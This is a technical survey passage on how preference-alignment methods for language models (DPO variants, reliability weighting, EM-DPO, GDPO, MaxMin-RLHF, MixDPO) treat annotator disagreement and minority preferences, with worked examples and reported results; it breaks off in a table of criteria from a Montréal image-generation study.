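To check whether the gap tracks agreement, the researchers asked GPT-4 to judge 512 training pairs 12 times each. Among the 20% of pairs with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half, and it matched the dataset's label for 83%. Among the 20% with the narrowest gaps, it gave the same answer every time for fewer than 40% and matched the label less than half the time. This test measures how consistent GPT-4's judgments are, which may differ from how much people agree.

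The table gives the tuned models' win rates against the preferred responses in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the widest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

The last two columns show the best result over several subset sizes, which inflates both. GPT-4 still judged the language models built from filtered data clearly better than those built from random subsets. But when Lin, Lu and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out data, filtering made little difference to how often the models predicted the human choices. The models trained on filtered data assigned higher probabilities to the recorded choices but did not rank more of them correctly. Performance fell when the researchers kept less than half the data,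 which they attribute to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

Other filters test whether several judges agree. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judges are three copies of a language model, Qwen3-8B, with different instructions. One scores helpfulness, one factuality and one conciseness, all from 1 to 10. A fourth copy looks for flaws and can subtract up to 0.15 points. The method keeps an output as a good example if all three scores are at least 7, or as a bad one if all are at most 4, provided the scores don't vary too much. Of 54,236 outputs from Mistral-7B, 1,871 (3.45%) passed.

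Training on the filtered data raised Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions graded by GPT-4o, from 7.41 to 7.50. A random selection of the same size lowered it to 7.10. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filtered data lowered the score from 7.85 to 7.80, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't support a general claim. The study also provides little evidence about disagreement between people, because its judges usually differ when an output has one quality and lacks another, as a helpful but long-winded answer does. Mistral's score on mathematics questions fell from 6.45 to 5.70, and the researchers suspect that the conciseness judge penalised long derivations.

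Filtering doesn't work reliably, either. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets, each time training Llama-3-8B with DPO and scoring its outputs with a reward model. In 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, the cleaned data gave a lower average score than the original data. One method raised the score on all four datasets and had the highest average on each. It scored both outputs in every comparison with six public reward models and removed the comparison if most of the models gave the higher score to the output that the annotator had rejected.

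Reversing these labels instead of removing them lowered the score on three of the four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average was 6.32 without cleaning, 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after reversal. This is a good reason for caution about relabelling, but another result on the same dataset is hard to explain. When Yeh and Li removed only the comparisons that all six reward models rejected, the score fell to 3.27. These should be the clearest mistakes, yet removing the larger set that most of the models rejected raised the score by a third. Scores may vary a lot between training runs, or reward models may measure the outcome poorly. The winning method also uses reward models both to select comparisons and to score the outcome, so some of its gain could come from preferences that these models share.

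None of these filters uses agreement among human annotators on the same comparison. Ali and colleagues tested filtering for this kind of consensus and found that keeping all ratings worked better.

### Hard examples and divided votes

Some comparisons may be harmful even if their labels are correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a model benefits only from comparisons within its capacity. They measure a comparison's difficulty by training a model with DPO on half of a dataset, calculating its loss on each comparison in the other half, and averaging over three runs. Models of different sizes, trained on different subsets, learned the comparisons in a similar order, so a comparison's difficulty seems fairly stable.

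Discarding the hardest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels, improved results on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, a language model judges the tested model's answers to 805 instructions against answers from a version of GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers, rose from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B.

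Gao, Li and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the hard examples aren't simply mislabelled. When they reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of another dataset, performance still fell. Larger models could also use more of the hard examples. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

The reversal test does not rule out that people would split evenly on the hard pairs, because either label would then be arbitrary and reversing it would not help. The results for larger models are better evidence for the capacity explanation.

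Filtering by loss can remove a minority's preferences when annotators want different things. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer sympathetic replies and 40% prefer brisk ones, and that a model has learned this split exactly. Each vote for a sympathetic reply then has a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and each vote for a brisk one −ln 0.4 = 0.92. Discarding the half of the votes with the highest loss removes every vote for a brisk reply and leaves a unanimous dataset. A filter based on the absolute score gap would not do this, because the gap for a pair is the same whichever reply the annotator chose.

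*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, a 2026 paper by Pang and colleagues, finds that difficult pairs, whose two outputs get close ratings from language models, are useful if the training suits them. This is compatible with the case for discarding hard examples, which Gao, Li and colleagues tested only with DPO. The two papers also define difficulty differently. Pang and colleagues use the gap between a model's ratings of the two outputs, while Gao, Li and colleagues use how badly a trained model predicts the label.

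Neither definition measures human disagreement. People may be unanimous about two outputs that a model rates almost equally, for instance because one contains an error the model missed. People also sometimes disagree sharply about outputs that a model scores far apart. The HelpSteer2 reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained gave wider score gaps to pairs with sharply opposed votes than to ties, so a filter that kept wide gaps would tend to remove the ties and keep many of the sharpest conflicts.

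### Estimating who is reliable

If a dataset records who cast each vote, a developer can keep the contested comparisons and give some annotators more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO adapts a statistical technique from 1979 for combining the judgments of several fallible observers.

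RGPO assumes that each comparison has a true answer, t, which is A, B or a tie. Each annotator j has a table of probabilities, where the entry C⁽ʲ⁾ₜₖ is the chance that the annotator answers k when the truth is t. The method alternates between two steps. First, it uses the current tables to estimate the true answer to each comparison:

$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

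Here y_j is annotator j's vote, and π_t is the overall frequency of answer t. The method then updates each annotator's table by counting how often they gave each answer when the truth was probably A, B or a tie. Once the estimates settle, an annotator's reliability is the average of their probabilities of answering correctly in those three cases. The method uses the most probable answer as the label and drops the comparison if that answer is a tie.

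Suppose three annotators have reliabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.6, with no ties and with A and B equally likely in advance. The first annotator votes for A and the other two vote for B. If the truth is A, the chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If the truth is B, it is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of A is therefore 0.152/0.170, or 89%, and RGPO labels the pair A despite the two-to-one vote for B. If the two less reliable annotators really are careless, this is better than a simple majority vote, because the weighted rule always follows the first annotator and is right 95% of the time, while the majority would be right 82% of the time.

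RGPO then decides how much the pair should count in training. It sets aside tie votes, adds up the reliabilities on each side, and converts these totals into shares. If H is the entropy of the shares in bits (1 for an even split, 0 for unanimity), the consistency score is s = 1 − H. The pair's DPO loss is multiplied by

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\big)$$

where λ controls how strongly the weight depends on consistency. In the example, A's share is 0.95/2.15 = 44%, so s is about 0.01. With λ at 1, the weight is 0.50, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous pair. By this second measure the balance of reliability still favors B, even though the label is now A. The two steps disagree because the first multiplies probabilities and the second adds reliabilities.

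In experiments on MultiPref, relabelling seemed to matter more than weighting. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.6% for ordinary DPO on majority labels and 38.3% for the full method. Reliability-based labels alone gave 37.5%, and weighting alone gave 35.8%. When Huang and colleagues used s directly as the weight, evenly split pairs counted for almost nothing and the win rate fell back to 35.5%, lower than when contested pairs had full weight. They suggest that such small weights made training too weak.

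Some of the benefit may come from filtering. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Both methods excluded ties from training, so RGPO trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. A control that removed the comparisons annotators said they were least confident about reached 36.1%, so that kind of filtering explains only a small part of the gain.

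The researchers also report gains on HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities. They treated all the ratings listed first as coming from one annotator, all those listed second as coming from another, and so on. These gains can hardly come from identifying reliable annotators, unless the order of the ratings happens to reflect who gave them.

### Letting the model judge its annotators

RGPO compares annotators with each other, so it needs several votes on at least some comparisons. RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, compares each vote with the predictions of the language model being trained, so one vote per comparison is enough.

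Each annotator has a single reliability, η, which is the probability that their vote is correct. Let m be the model's current estimate of the probability that the chosen output really is better. For DPO this is the usual Bradley-Terry prediction. The probability that the vote is correct is then

$$w = \frac{m\,\eta}{m\,\eta + (1-m)(1-\eta)}$$

The model trains on the loss −[w log m + (1 − w) log(1 − m)], which treats the vote as a w-to-(1 − w) split instead of a unanimous choice. An annotator's new reliability is the average of w over their votes. In practice, Cao and colleagues start every annotator's reliability at 0.9 and move it a tenth of the way toward the new average after each small batch of data.

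At the start of DPO training, m is 0.5 for every vote, so w equals η, or 0.9. Suppose the model later gives the opposite choice a probability of 0.95, so m falls to 0.05. Then w is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095) = 0.32. The slope of the loss is m − w, compared with m − 1 for an ordinary vote, so the vote now pushes the model with a strength of 0.27 instead of 0.95.

Cao and colleagues say the loss reverses direction when w is low, but this happens only if η is below one half. For any annotator whose η is above one half, w is larger than m, and the vote still pushes the model toward the recorded choice, only more weakly.

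The table shows how each method changed DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 when added to training on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators.

| Method | Language model | DPO | DPO with reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPO | Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |

RE-PO's gains are larger, but other results raise doubts about whether they depend on knowing who gave each label. Cao and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback prompts with no annotator identities, treating all labels as one annotator's. The win rate rose from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama and from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral. These gains of 3.3 and 7.0 points are about as large as those on MultiPref. Much of the benefit could therefore come from reducing the weight of labels that the model gives a low probability,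 regardless of who provided them.

The seven-point gain is also the best of eight settings. With other starting reliabilities or update speeds, Mistral still gained between 1.6 and 4.9 points over plain DPO. In the same tests, Chowdhury and colleagues' older correction, which assumes a known flip rate, scored slightly below plain DPO on Mistral and 3.5 points below it on Llama.

AlpacaEval 2 uses an automatic judge to score general quality, and MultiPref's annotators never saw the tuned models' answers. A model's win rate could rise because its answers became clearer and better organised, even if they moved away from what many annotators chose. To measure whether tuning brought a model closer to the group's preferences, researchers would have to show the annotators outputs from the tuned and reference models, or at least test both models separately on each annotator's held-out votes.

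### When the unreliable annotators are a minority

In the two-to-one example, two annotators each had a reliability of 0.6. They might have answered carelessly two times in five. But an annotator who reports their own preference 95% of the time would have the same reliability if that preference was the opposite of the majority's on about two comparisons in five. RGPO would then override two people's sincere answers. Huang and colleagues write that the "true" preference is a statistical summary and need not be the one correct answer, but their calculation counts every departure from it as an error.

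The problem gets worse if the minority disagrees consistently. Suppose seven annotators always want sympathetic replies, three always want brisk ones, and all ten follow their own taste 95% of the time. RGPO takes the majority's answer as the truth, so it gives each of the seven a reliability of 0.95 and each of the three a reliability of 0.05. In a typical seven-to-three vote, the three then hold only 2% of the total reliability, and RGPO treats the pair as almost unanimous. With λ at 1, the pair's weight is 0.84, up from 0.56 when everyone counts equally. RGPO is designed to train less on contested pairs, but it trains on this one nearly as hard as on a unanimous pair.

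RE-PO can do the same thing. The table shows an idealised case. Every comparison is between a sympathetic reply and a brisk one, 60% of annotators always choose the sympathetic reply and 40% always choose the brisk one, and the model fits the weighted votes fully in each round.

| Round | Reliability of the 60% | Reliability of the 40% | Model's estimate that the sympathetic reply is better |
|---|---|---|---|
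| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 58% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 80% |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 99% |

Ordinary training would stop at 60%, but here each small shift toward the majority makes the minority look less reliable, which causes a further shift. By the fifth round, the minority's estimated reliability is below one half, so its votes for brisk replies count as evidence for sympathetic ones.

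The method can also discount the majority's labels. Cao and colleagues warn that a badly misaligned starting model could mislead it. DPO avoids this at first because all its predictions start at 50%, but training methods without a reference model start from the model's existing preferences. If the starting estimate for the sympathetic reply were 30%, the same calculation would end up marking the 60% majority's labels as unreliable.

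Real datasets mix many kinds of comparison, and most minorities share most of the majority's wishes, so the effect should usually be weaker. Nobody can tell from the published estimates how often it occurs. On MultiPref, both methods find a tail of annotators with low reliability. Huang and colleagues trace their lowest scores mainly to people who labelled very few comparisons, which suggests a lack of data more than carelessness or unusual wishes.

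The theoretical guarantee for RE-PO is not conclusive, because it assumes a model that already matches the true preferences. Cao and colleagues also tested the reliability estimates by adding known amounts of noise to copies of a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. But the noise was synthetic error, so the test could not show what happens to annotators with consistent but different preferences.

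Neither method uses repeated answers to the same comparison, which would distinguish the two kinds of annotator whose reliability is 0.6. An annotator who errs at random 40% of the time would give the same answer twice on about 52% of comparisons, while one who follows their own preferences 95% of the time would do so on about 90%.

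## Experiments that treat disagreement as different wishes

If seven annotators always want sympathetic replies and three always want brisk ones, reliability weighting treats the three as careless. A developer who treats the votes as real preferences has two groups to satisfy, and the pooled 70% vote for sympathetic replies doesn't match either group's preference. The developer could give each group its own model, train a single compromise model, or train one model that gives both kinds of reply in proportion to the size of each group.

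### What a method has to know

If the dataset labels every comparison by group, the developer can fit each group's votes separately. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) uses such groups in reinforcement learning. It scores each output relative to its own group's rewards, so that the majority's signal doesn't outweigh the minority's.

If the data record only which comparisons came from the same annotator, an algorithm can look for annotators who tend to make similar choices. According to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the typical approach is to cluster annotators by demographics or by their choices and fit one reward function to each cluster.

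Without labels or identities, the developer has to add an assumption, because anonymous choices between two outputs don't reveal the types of people behind them. The survey mentions one alternative, fitting a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the vote shares. In the earlier cycle among 900 people, three reward functions, one for each bloc's ranking, could reproduce the two-thirds majority on every pair. But in general, different sets of reward functions can match the same shares.

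### Fitting a group's spread of beliefs

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied what DPO does to unpopular opinions. They used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. They had GPT-3.5 rephrase the questions and write replies expressing each answer. For each comparison, they drew the preferred reply in proportion to how often people in a country gave that answer, and the rejected reply at random.

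They then trained two small language models with DPO and tracked the reward margin, the score gap between the preferred and rejected replies. The margin rose during training when the preferred reply expressed the country's most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling when that reply expressed the least common opinion.

A model that fits conflicting votes correctly has a negative margin on the minority votes, so negative margins there don't support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that such votes impair DPO. On one question, about the European Union's response to climate change, 56% answered "somewhat good job" and 8% answered "very bad job". If the rejected answer in each pair is equally likely to be any of the other answers, "somewhat good" is preferred to "very bad" in 87.5% of their comparisons. The correct margin for a vote that prefers "very bad" is therefore ln(0.08/0.56)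 = −1.95.

The harm comes when DPO turns these scores into probabilities. The votes fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly if each answer's score is the log of its share, so at the optimum

$$\pi^*(b) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\; s_b^{1/\beta}$$

where s_b is the share of people who hold belief b. If the reference model has already learned the shares by imitation, π_ref(b) equals s_b, and DPO raises each share to the power 1 + 1/β. Even at β = 1, "somewhat good" would grow from 56% to 81% of replies, and "very bad" would shrink from 8% to under 2%. At β = 0.1, "somewhat good" would take more than 99.9%.

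Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), the method that Yao and colleagues propose, splits the task in two. The model first states a belief b, such as "very bad job", and then writes a reply y that expresses it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_b p_\theta(y \mid b, x)\, p_\theta(b \mid x)$$

The first part of training uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to move the model's probability for each belief toward the share of the group that holds it. The second part is DPO with the belief included in the prompt. The model should always prefer the critical reply when the prompt includes "very bad job" and the approving reply when it includes "somewhat good job". The two votes no longer conflict because each is tied to a different belief.

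The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B, the larger of the two models. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the country's, which is 0 when the two match. GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed the belief the model had just stated.

| Country | Distance after imitation only | Distance after DPO | Distance after GDPO | Replies that match the stated belief, DPO | Replies that match the stated belief, GDPO |
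|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 47% | 58% |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 39% | 57% |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 47% | 59% |

After imitation training, DPO made the spread of beliefs much less accurate, as the formula predicts, and GDPO made it more accurate. When the researchers trained with each part of GDPO's loss alone, only the first part made the spread more accurate. That part amounts to fitting known survey shares directly, so its success isn't surprising.

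A bigger concern is that even after GDPO, about two in five replies didn't express the stated belief, so the spread of opinions users read could differ from the spread the researchers measured.

GDPO also had the smallest distance of the three methods on Amazon film reviews, where the "belief" is a star rating from 1 to 5. Real customers wrote the reviews, but nobody compared them, so the researchers treated each review as preferred to another review of the same film with a different rating.

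GDPO needs a separate model for each group and an explicit belief for every output, but most preference datasets don't record beliefs. Yao and colleagues suggest using software to infer them from the text. That might work for opinions about climate policy, but it is harder to see what belief would explain a preference for short answers.

### Finding hidden types with EM-DPO

EM-DPO, the algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues built alongside their result on three-way choices, needs annotator identities but no group labels. It assumes that each annotator belongs to one of K hidden types and trains one language model per type. It alternates between an expectation step, which estimates each annotator's type, and a maximisation step, which retrains the models. In the expectation step, the probability that annotator i belongs to type k is

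$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{a_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell} a_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

where a_k is the current estimate of the type's share of annotators, and P_k(choice_ij) is the probability that model k gives to the annotator's j-th choice.

Suppose ten annotators each make five comparisons between a sympathetic and a brisk reply. Six of them choose the sympathetic reply four times out of five, and the other four choose the brisk reply four times out of five. Across all fifty comparisons, the sympathetic reply is chosen 56% of the time. Now suppose there are two models that start with equal shares. One predicts a 70% chance that an annotator chooses the sympathetic reply, and the other predicts a 30% chance.

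If an annotator chose sympathy four of the five times, the probability of those choices is 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.072 under the first model and 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.006 under the second. The annotator therefore has a 93% probability of belonging to the first type. For an annotator who chose the brisk reply four times, that probability is 7%.

The maximisation step sets each type's share to the average of these probabilities, which is 59% for the first type. It then trains each model with DPO on everyone's votes, weighting each vote by the probability that the annotator belongs to that model's type. If the models fit the weighted votes fully, their predictions move to 77% and 26%. After a few more rounds the predictions settle near 79% and 21%, close to the two sets of annotators' real rates.

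The separation depends on having several choices per person. An annotator who made only one comparison and chose sympathy would have just a 70% probability of belonging to the first type in the first round. The separation also depends on the starting point. If the two models started out identical, they would give every annotator a 50% probability of belonging to each type and never separate, so the researchers start from a rough grouping made by a standard clustering method. They acknowledge that a poor start can lead the algorithm to a poor answer.

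To test EM-DPO, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated 1,500 annotators from GlobalOpinionQA's answer shares for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. They trained Mistral 7B with K = 4. For each country, they picked the model with the largest average reward margin on that country's held-out data.

| Training method | Britain (15% of annotators) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
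|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with the true country labels | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

The figures are the shares of held-out choices that the model ranked correctly. Compared with pooled training, EM-DPO gained about three points for Britain, the smallest group, lost nearly two for Indonesia, and gained half a point on average. The researchers put more weight on reward margins, which were 29% to 39% larger than under pooled training. But a larger margin means the model separates the two replies more widely, not that it ranks more pairs correctly. Even using the true labels helped little, which suggests that the four countries' simulated answers didn't conflict very often.

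A second experiment included two simulated personalities with exactly opposite tastes, and each annotator made only one choice. With choices between two options, EM-DPO ranked 51.5% and 55.0% of the opposed personalities' choices correctly, which is little better than guessing. With choices among three options, it reached 58.4% for both. Training on the true labels gave 76% and 77%. Three-way choices helped, as the theory predicts, but with a dataset of realistic size, most of the gap between EM-DPO and training on the true labels remained.

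### One model that limits the worst-off type's loss

A developer who can't tell which type a user belongs to needs a single model. Chidambaram and colleagues choose it by regret, which is how much reward a type loses by getting the shared model instead of its own:

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

Here π_k* is the model trained for type k, and r_k is that type's reward. The aim is to minimize the largest of these regrets, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

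In the earlier worst-off example, type 1 values A at 2 and B at 0, and type 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. Always giving A causes a regret of 0 for type 1 and 1 for type 2, while always giving B causes a regret of 2 for type 1 and 0 for type 2. If we ignore the drift penalty, the best choice is to give A two-thirds of the time, which leaves both types with a regret of 2/3.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed maximising the reward of whichever type gets the least. In this example, that rule chooses A only one-third of the time, because type 2 gets less from its favourite output. The rule is open to Shirali and colleagues' objection that adding a constant to one type's rewards can change the result. Regret avoids this problem because it subtracts one reward from another, which cancels the constant.

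It has its own drawbacks. The size of the gaps still matters, so a type that chooses more consistently gets more influence. The number of people in a type doesn't matter, so the model would still give B a third of the time if type 2 were one annotator in a hundred. This protects a small minority with a real and lasting wish, but it equally protects a few annotators who misread the instructions and were counted as a type.

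The algorithm starts with equal weights on the types. In each round, it trains briefly with DPO, measures each type's regret, and raises the weights of the types with the most regret. After 20 rounds on the GlobalOpinionQA data, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for pooled DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the four models at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, respectively. The worst-off type in the GlobalOpinionQA experiment was Mexico, with 30% of the annotators, so the type that loses most from pooling isn't necessarily the smallest.

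These regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by EM-DPO's own models, so they are wrong if the algorithm has found the wrong types. The personality experiment gives some reason to worry about this, because the researchers used four types for three personalities.

Chakraborty and colleagues showed more directly how pooling preferences can fail a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes and trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences. The model ranked 70% of the second group's choices correctly when the groups were equal in size, but only 42%, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times as large.

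Their algorithm assigns each annotator wholly to one type, and it sorted all the simulated users correctly within four rounds. The resulting language model beat its starting model in 55% to 60% of comparisons for both groups on all three datasets, as judged by GPT-4. The single-reward model trained on a ten-to-one mixture won only 45% or 46% of comparisons for the minority.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage, however, because the researchers seem to have trained it on evenly divided users. The method's advantage for the second group was 2 to 8 points over a single-reward model trained on an even mixture. The test used only 50 prompts.

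### Preferences that differ in strength

MixDPO needs neither group labels nor identities, because it makes a much weaker assumption about how people differ. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, note that ordinary DPO uses one β for every comparison. In the loss, β controls how sharply a score gap turns into a choice, so a fixed β implies that all preferences are equally strong. MixDPO instead draws β from a distribution and learns the distribution's shape during training:

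$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

Here Δ is the log of how much training has changed the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one.

Suppose β is 0.02 for half of comparisons and 0.18 for the other half, averaging 0.1. When a vote goes against a model that has already moved far the other way (Δ = −50), ordinary DPO with β = 0.1 pushes back with a strength of 0.099. MixDPO pushes back with a strength of only 0.015, because the vote probably came from someone with a weak preference. Like reliability weighting, this risks giving too little weight to votes from a minority with a strong preference.

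Both possible values of β are positive, so everyone in this model leans toward the same output, some more firmly than others. Imai and colleagues likewise describe the method as modelling how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. The method also cannot distinguish weak preferences from careless ones.

Their most useful finding came from using ordinary DPO to train a Llama model with about a billion parameters on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from several cultures. They calculated the average gap in log probability between chosen and rejected outputs for annotators at each level of education. The gap varied widely between groups and tended to be below the overall average for the smaller ones.

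An average over all comparisons can hide this. If one group supplies 900 comparisons with an average gap of 2 and another supplies 100 with an average gap of −1, the overall average is 1.7. Weighting the two groups equally gives 0.5. The pattern held in both datasets, and it comes from real people's votes. But averages for small groups are less certain, and the finding doesn't show why the fit was weaker. Less educated and more educated annotators might want different things, or some groups might choose less predictably.

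MixDPO with Pythia-2.8B raised the average gap for every age, gender, education and employment group examined in PRISM. As with EM-DPO's margins, the larger gaps may simply mean that the model separated outputs more widely. The share of each group's choices that the model ranked correctly would be a better test.

The win rates are even less convincing. GPT-4-Turbo compared each tuned model's outputs with those of a model trained only by imitation. The table shows the paper's main results for Pythia-2.8B. "Log-normal" and "gamma" are two shapes for the distribution of β.

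| Dataset | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Anthropic HH | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

The gamma version gained 11 points on PRISM and lost 11 on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness from a smaller pool of annotators. An appendix gives different figures for what appear to be the same settings. There, DPO wins 58.7% on PRISM and the gamma version 64.0%, a gain of about five points. On Anthropic HH, the log-normal version scores four points below DPO instead of two points above. Discrepancies this large suggest that the smaller gains may be noise.

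### How the methods compare

| | GDPO | MaxMin-RLHF | EM-DPO with min-max regret | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about disagreement | Members of a group hold different beliefs | Annotators belong to a few types with different rewards | Annotators belong to a few types with different rewards | Everyone leans the same way, but with different strength |
| Data needed | A belief for each output and the share of the group that holds it | Annotator identities and the number of types | Annotator identities and the number of types, ideally with three-way choices | Ordinary anonymous comparisons |
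| What training optimises | Match to the group's spread of beliefs, then preferences given a belief | The lowest reward of any type | The largest regret of any type | Fit to the votes, averaged over possible strengths |
| Who gains | People with minority beliefs, who see their view some of the time | The type with the lowest reward | The type that loses most from a shared model | Possibly groups whose votes DPO fits poorly |
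| Who may lose | Anyone who wants their own view every time | Large types, which give up reward for small ones | Large types, which give up reward for small ones | People who firmly want the opposite of the majority |
| Evaluation | Real survey shares and film reviews, synthetic dialogues, GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4 as both annotators and judge | Simulated annotators' held-out choices | Real annotators' held-out choices, GPT-4-Turbo as judge |

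In none of these experiments did people read the tuned model's outputs and say whether it served them better.

### The cost of splitting a population

Splitting annotators into groups leaves fewer comparisons for each group. Guaranteeing that a 60% majority is found takes about 150 votes in one population, so it takes about 600 to do the same for each of four equal groups. A group that makes up a tenth of annotators supplies 150 votes only once the whole population has cast 1,500.

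Pooling can therefore serve a small group better than using only its own data, if its wishes are close to everyone else's. Suppose 55% of a small group prefers A, compared with 65% of everyone else, and the group casts 20 of 100 votes. An estimate from the group's own votes is typically off by 11 percentage points, while the pooled share is typically off by 9. With ten times as many votes from both the group and the rest, the errors fall to about 4 and 8 points, so the group's own estimate is more accurate. If only 30% of the group prefers A, compared with 70% of the rest, the pooled share is off by more than 30 points, and the group's own votes give a far better estimate even when there are only 20 of them.

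Modeling disagreement also takes more computing. Chidambaram and colleagues note that EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, and its computing time grows at least as fast. MixDPO added only 2% to 10% to DPO's training time.

Some methods ease both problems by sharing most of what they learn across annotators. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) represents each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of a few common reward functions. Everyone's comparisons train the common functions, and only the weights are specific to each person. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) learns shared components from anonymous feedback, then uses each new user's answers to a few questions to decide how to combine them for that user.

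Another option is to collect a limited number of human labels where they help most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict most people's choices and collects real labels for the rest. The rule for allocating real labels favors people whose choices the model predicts badly. At one setting, the same improvement in accuracy counts about four times as much for someone with a label-quality score of 0.6 as for someone with 0.9. With real labels on 20% of comparisons, training closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between using only predicted labels and using only real ones. However, the people in these training experiments were synthetic profiles, and a developer would need a detailed profile of each annotator.

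Splitting annotators into groups also doesn't correct errors that every group shares. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) give each annotator a number for how much they favor some attribute, such as length. They prove that we can infer from votes how these numbers differ between annotators, but not their average. If every group overrates long answers, every group's model will learn to write them, and we couldn't tell from the votes whether long answers really were better.

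Members of the same group may also disagree with each other. In Chidambaram and colleagues' simulation, 84% of Mexican respondents supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. Each simulated Mexican answered each question by a separate random draw from the country's shares for that question, so nobody held a stable set of views that differed from the country's. Real Mexicans who oppose using the army might agree on many other questions, both with each other and with some people in Pakistan or Britain. The most useful types could then cut across countries, and a method that grouped people by country would miss them.

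The original problem can also recur within a type. If 60% of the people in a type prefer A and 40% prefer B, DPO with a small β would still make that type's model give A nearly every time. Adding more types could separate the two groups, but only if the data contain enough choices from each person to show which group they belong to.

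## Tests of whether a tuned model moved toward a group

In the mathematics of split votes, a wide majority pushes a model harder than a narrow one, so training should move a model further toward groups whose members agree with each other. To test this, a researcher must measure how much each group's members agreed before training and how much more often they choose the tuned model's outputs than the reference model's.

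Researchers in Montréal asked residents to compare images from a tuned and an untuned model, but reported no agreement statistics for the six qualities they judged. Another team measured agreement within groups of Americans and Germans, but used a language model, rather than the groups, to score the results. Neither project directly tests whether a tuned model moved toward a group, though both give some idea of what else might make a model move.

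### Drawing public spaces for Montréal

Stable Diffusion XL generates images from text descriptions, so planners could use it to show residents what a new park or plaza might look like. Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025, *LIVS*) worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal to make the model's images reflect what residents want from such places. Workshop participants proposed 634 ideas about inclusive public space, which they and the researchers merged and ranked to produce six criteria.

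| Criterion | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | Ramps, tactile paving, clear signs |
| Safety | Good lighting, visibility, protective barriers |
| Comfort | Seating, shade, cleanliness, protection from noise |
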